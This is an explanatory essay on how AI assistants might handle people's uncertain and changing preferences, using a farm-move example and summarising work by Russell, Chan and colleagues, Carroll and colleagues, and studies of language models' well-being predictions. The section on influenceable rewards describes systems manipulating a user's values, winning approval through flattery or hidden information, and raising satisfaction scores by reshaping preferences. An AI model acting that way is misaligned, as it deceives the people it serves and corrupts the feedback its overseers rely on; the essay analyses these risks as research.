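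Even if every rater has had the experience, choices between two outcomes show how many people prefer each one but not how much they gain or lose by it. Suppose that 100 people have lived both in a city and on a remote farm. They all value city life at 0, while ten value the farm at 10, sixty at 3 and thirty at −12. Seventy of them prefer the farm, so the fitted gap in its favour is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if the other thirty valued the farm at −1 instead of −12. Having people compare the farm with lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed, could reveal how strong each person's preferences are.

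### Three assistants and a remote farm

Suppose a woman who has always lived in a city asks an AI assistant whether to move to such a farm, and nothing sets her apart from these hundred people. The right credences are then 0.1 that the farm is worth 10 to her, 0.6 that it is worth 3 and 0.3 that it is worth −12.

An assistant that acts on the most common report uses the value 3 and recommends moving. One that takes the expectation gets −0.8, as in the adoption example, and recommends staying. One that can also arrange a reversible trial, perhaps by finding a farmhouse to rent before she sells her flat, values the trial at 2.8 minus its cost and recommends it if the cost is below 2.8. All three have the same reports, so their recommendations differ because of how their designers told them to use the reports and which options they could offer.

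The second assistant seems clearly better than the first, but it depends heavily on counting the unhappy minority. Suppose half of them moved back to the city and never filled in the survey. The remaining reports total 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.15 × (−12) = 1, and dividing by the 0.85 of people who answered gives an average of about 1.2. The assistant would now recommend moving, because its data leaves out some of the people who hated the farm. A trial also protects her against this mistake, as long as she can still return if she dislikes the farm.

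However, she won't learn much about February on a farm from a week there in June. And if moving were as hard to reverse as having a child, the third assistant would have nothing to arrange. It might still help her distinguish versions of the move, such as a farm near a town. London and Mohseni's theorem supports making such distinctions when she can choose among the versions.

### Machines that allow for people not knowing what they want

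In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell repeats three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. He argues that this uncertainty would make machines easier to control and more deferential.

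In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses durian to show that people can be uncertain about their own preferences. Someone who has never tried it doesn't know whether she will like it. A machine that took her refusal as evidence that she dislikes the taste would be overinterpreting her behaviour. It could learn more from how people with similar tastes reacted to durian, and more still from whether she takes a second bite after trying it.

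How much a machine gains by deferring to the woman considering the farm therefore depends on what she knows. If she knew the farm's value to her, she would accept it at 10 or 3 and refuse it at −12, so letting her decide would have an expected value of 2.8. Moving her without asking would have an expected value of −0.8. If she doesn't know, letting her decide has an expected value of −0.8 if she would say yes and 0 if she would say no. Russell doesn't make this calculation, and a machine should let her decide in any case because it is her life. But the calculation shows that she can decide much better if the machine first helps her find out what the farm is like.

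*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot helping someone who is still learning her own tastes. A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines whose average payouts the player doesn't know. In each round, the person says which machine she wants to play, and the robot plays that one or another. She sees the reward, but the robot sees only her requests.

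The robot's task is easy if she already knows which arm is best and only makes occasional mistakes. It can pull the arm she has requested most often, and the expected total loss from wrong choices stays finite however long they play. But Chan and colleagues proved that this strategy can fail when she is still learning. Suppose marmalade toast is always worth 4 to our chooser, while Vegemite toast is worth 10 on half of mornings and 2 on the others, an average of 6. If she first tastes Vegemite on a bad morning and always asks for whatever has been best so far, she goes back to marmalade. A robot that copies her most frequent request then serves marmalade every day, and she loses an average of 2 points a morning without either of them finding out.

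A robot designed for someone who is still learning what she likes first has her try the options, then watches what she asks for, and only then settles on what seems best. If she ends up asking most often for the option that has gone best on average, the robot can bring its rate of wrong choices close to zero by retrying every option at longer and longer intervals.

Chan and colleagues also found that a person who chooses better on her own isn't always easier to help. Someone who repeats her last choice after a good result and switches after a bad one will keep wasting rounds when she plays alone. But if every result is either good or bad, the robot can infer from her requests exactly how the last round went, and together they can do as well as the best possible player. It may therefore be more useful for a person's choices to reveal how she liked what she tried than for them to be good choices.

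*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) models people who avoid risk. Like the original model, it suits choices among foods, desks and playlists better than major decisions, because a robot can serve someone Vegemite several times, but nobody can repeatedly try out parenthood. The original model also assumes that each option's average reward stays the same, whereas living on a farm for years may change what a person enjoys.

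### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on people's *extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He meant this for humanity as a whole, with the AI acting where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B serves Fred's wishes better by giving him box B.

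Fred knows that he wants the diamond but is wrong about where it is. A person who has never tasted durian doesn't know how much she would like it, so an AI would have to work out how she would value the taste once she knew it. That question has a reasonably clear answer for durian, but the objections to fully informed advisers also apply when the choice is between whole lives. If differently informed versions of her disagreed, Yudkowsky's proposal would presumably give the AI no reason to push her either way. That is sensible, but it leaves her without help on the choices that trouble her most.

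### When the system can change what people value

An assistant that advises someone for years may also change her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this. They started from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which a system takes actions, each action moves the world from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores every step. They then added the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgments. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The total score for a course of events is then

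$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step *t*, $a_t$ is the system's action, and *H* is the number of steps. Designers have to decide which θ should do the scoring.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He currently scores this at −100, but as a believer he would score each further step at 100. If the system scores each step by the values Bob holds at the time, showing him conspiracy theories has a positive total score by the third step, even though he never wanted to become a believer.

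Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose values should count. The last column of the table below applies each answer to the adoption applicant discussed earlier, who isn't in their paper. Suppose she scores each year of parenthood at −2 under her present values and at 6 under the values she would have after a year as a parent. She scores a childless year at 0 under both. Suppose also that she will adopt only if the system encourages her.

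| Notion of alignment | Values that score each step | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at that step | Encourages her |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Encourages her |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at that step without the system | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at that step, but the system may not alter how her values develop | Nothing |
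| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | One set the designer considers correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, none of which may prefer that the system do nothing | Nothing |

Final reward is appealing because it uses hindsight, but it ignores every earlier objection, so a system can do well by manipulating people into approving of what it did. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF for language models resembles this, because people judge responses after reading them, and a response can win approval by flattering them or hiding information.

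Going by initial values can lock people into views they would have outgrown, even though it looks safer. It can also push people into lives they would hate. In another of their examples, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that uses his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, though he comes to score every step at −10. This is the closest of their examples to Paul's problem, because the man's ambition concerns a life he has never lived. Unlike Paul's chooser, he wants that life even if it won't make him happy.

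The more cautious answers also have drawbacks. A system that follows natural shifts does not help people change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, and it can still push the poet into his unhappy life. Under constrained real-time reward, the best action in most of the examples is to do nothing. A myopic system, which looks only one step ahead, will still offer clickbait, because people enjoy it now and lose trust later. Another option is to choose a privileged set of values, a category in which Carroll and colleagues include extrapolated volition. This requires a moral judgment about which values are correct, and pursuing those values can still lead a person away from them.

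Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a system to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of values she could have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other beats under some of those sets of values without doing worse under others. But if even one possible version of her objects, as the applicant's present self does, the system may be unable to do anything. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between systems that add value cautiously but may favour inaction too much, and systems that depend on contested judgments about which influence is acceptable.

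They also point out that the mathematics may not settle which answer is right. If we keep Bob's numbers and change the story, the same influence can seem welcome. A first taste of Vegemite also changes a person's cognitive state in this broad sense, but few people would call it manipulation. To tell the cases apart, we need something like the earlier distinction between learning and a change of taste, which the model doesn't make.

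Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers know everyone's reward functions, now and later. When they don't, the two problems can combine. Suppose an assistant advises many people about farms and its designers score it on how satisfied those people are later. Moving averages −0.8 per person, so the assistant scores better by not recommending it. But if its messages could bring one mover in ten from −12 to 3, the average would become 0.1 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × (−12) = 0.7, and the assistant would score better by recommending the move. A designer who looked only at the scores couldn't tell whether the messages had taught people to mend the roof and meet their neighbours, which would be good advice, or had cut them off from anyone who missed the city, because the scores would rise just as much either way.

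### The case against preferences as the target

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two co-authors argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a user's preferences are the wrong target. They hold that people form preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that a single utility function can't represent values a person is unable to compare. They also deny that rationality requires people to maximise expected utility. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on.

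The assistant advising about the farm might be held to a standard like the one we expect of a good doctor or careers adviser. It would tell the woman that most people are glad they moved, that a large minority are very unhappy, and that she could rent first. It wouldn't need to decide what the farm is worth to her. This standard seems right for an assistant that only gives advice, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't apply their ideas this way. It helps less when a system must act on someone's behalf. A doctor treating an unconscious patient, for example, still has to estimate how the patient would find life afterwards.

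Kanwal and Tran (2026) make a related criticism in *Constructive Alignment*. They describe preferences as constantly changing and layered, from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values. They say that people partly construct their preferences while being asked about them. According to research they cite, choosing something most often makes people like it more when their original preference was weak or uncertain. If so, an assistant that keeps asking a childless person whether she wants children may help create the preference it records, because her preferences about having them are likely to be her least settled.

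One proposal is that designers should govern how a system influences people's preferences over time, and aim for changes that are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. This addresses the danger that a system will change people's preferences in bad ways, which reward models ignore. But a convert and a person who refused to convert can each endorse their own values on reflection, so designers still need a way to decide whose reflection counts.

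### Weighing experiences on testimony alone

Whatever its goal, a system that must weigh human experiences needs some idea of how good or bad they are. Whether any AI system has experiences is disputed. If a system has none, its only evidence about human experiences is what people say and do.

Dougherty and colleagues' Mystery Closet gives a reason to think this could be enough, since Mary relied only on customers' reports. A language model draws on many more reports than she could read. And if Pettigrew is right that decision theory needs only credences and utilities, a system can calculate that a move is worth −0.8 even if it can't imagine farm life. None of these philosophers was writing about AI, so this extends their arguments.

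Extending Mary's case to AI systems is open to question because Mary has valued other things. When customers say they greatly enjoyed the closet, she can compare their enjoyment with her own enjoyment of music or food. A system without experiences has no enjoyment of its own to use for comparison. It can learn that people call both grief and a cancelled flight "devastating", but it has to work out which is worse from people's other words and behaviour.

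An AI system can often weigh human experiences without feeling anything itself, because it can use the choices people make about them. For example, people give up years of life to avoid some conditions but only small sums of money to avoid others. The system would still have to settle how one person's scale compares with another's, but so would any human adviser. Its lack of experience therefore looks more like missing evidence than a complete barrier. This lack should matter most where reports are scarce or people's words are a poor guide to how they feel.

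Measurements of language models give some support to both sides. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) found close agreement between models' and people's ratings in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*. They gave four models facts about people's income, health, work and beliefs, and asked the models to predict each person's life satisfaction. The data came from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression, which had the advantage of being fitted to answers from the same survey.

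The errors were largest for the least satisfied people, which is worrying for a choice like the farm, where the result depends on how bad things are for unhappy people. The models also made countries look more alike than they are. Adjusted for individual circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below that of the United States to 1.0 point above it, but in the models' estimates the differences were mostly within half a point.

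Pataranutaporn and colleagues then tested whether the models were relying on wording. They gave the models invented findings that linked life satisfaction to absurd things, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, and then asked about new descriptions whose wording lay between the two. In three of the four models, predictions changed smoothly with the wording, though nothing in the findings supported this. A system that reasons like this could badly misjudge a new experience that people describe in familiar words. The models were small by 2025 standards, and newer ones may do better.

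Accuracy about groups also doesn't guarantee accuracy about the person asking. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would. Many models had a low average error only because their answers stayed close to what is typical of everyone. Such a model would give the woman considering the farm a summary of the survey, but no information about which group she belongs to.

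Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how various gains and losses of money would feel. They note that models learn from text full of people's reports of their feelings, and they don't take the answers as evidence that models feel anything. When the models rated amounts one at a time, most rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people given the same task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. An assistant that halved losses like this would treat the farm's −12 as −6 and recommend moving.

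When two of the models rated many amounts together, the difference largely disappeared or reversed, and it was mostly absent from the models' choices between gambles. This makes it less likely that an assistant would act on such ratings, but it also means the value a model gives an outcome can depend on how someone asks. The ratings were also in the first person, so they don't show how well a model would predict a user's feelings.

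None of these studies asked models to predict how a particular person would feel about an experience they had never had. Researchers could have people and a model each forecast those people's reactions to a first experience, such as an unfamiliar food or a move abroad, and compare both forecasts with what the people later report. They could also include a forecast based only on the average report of others, which the model would have to beat to show that it had learned anything about the individual.
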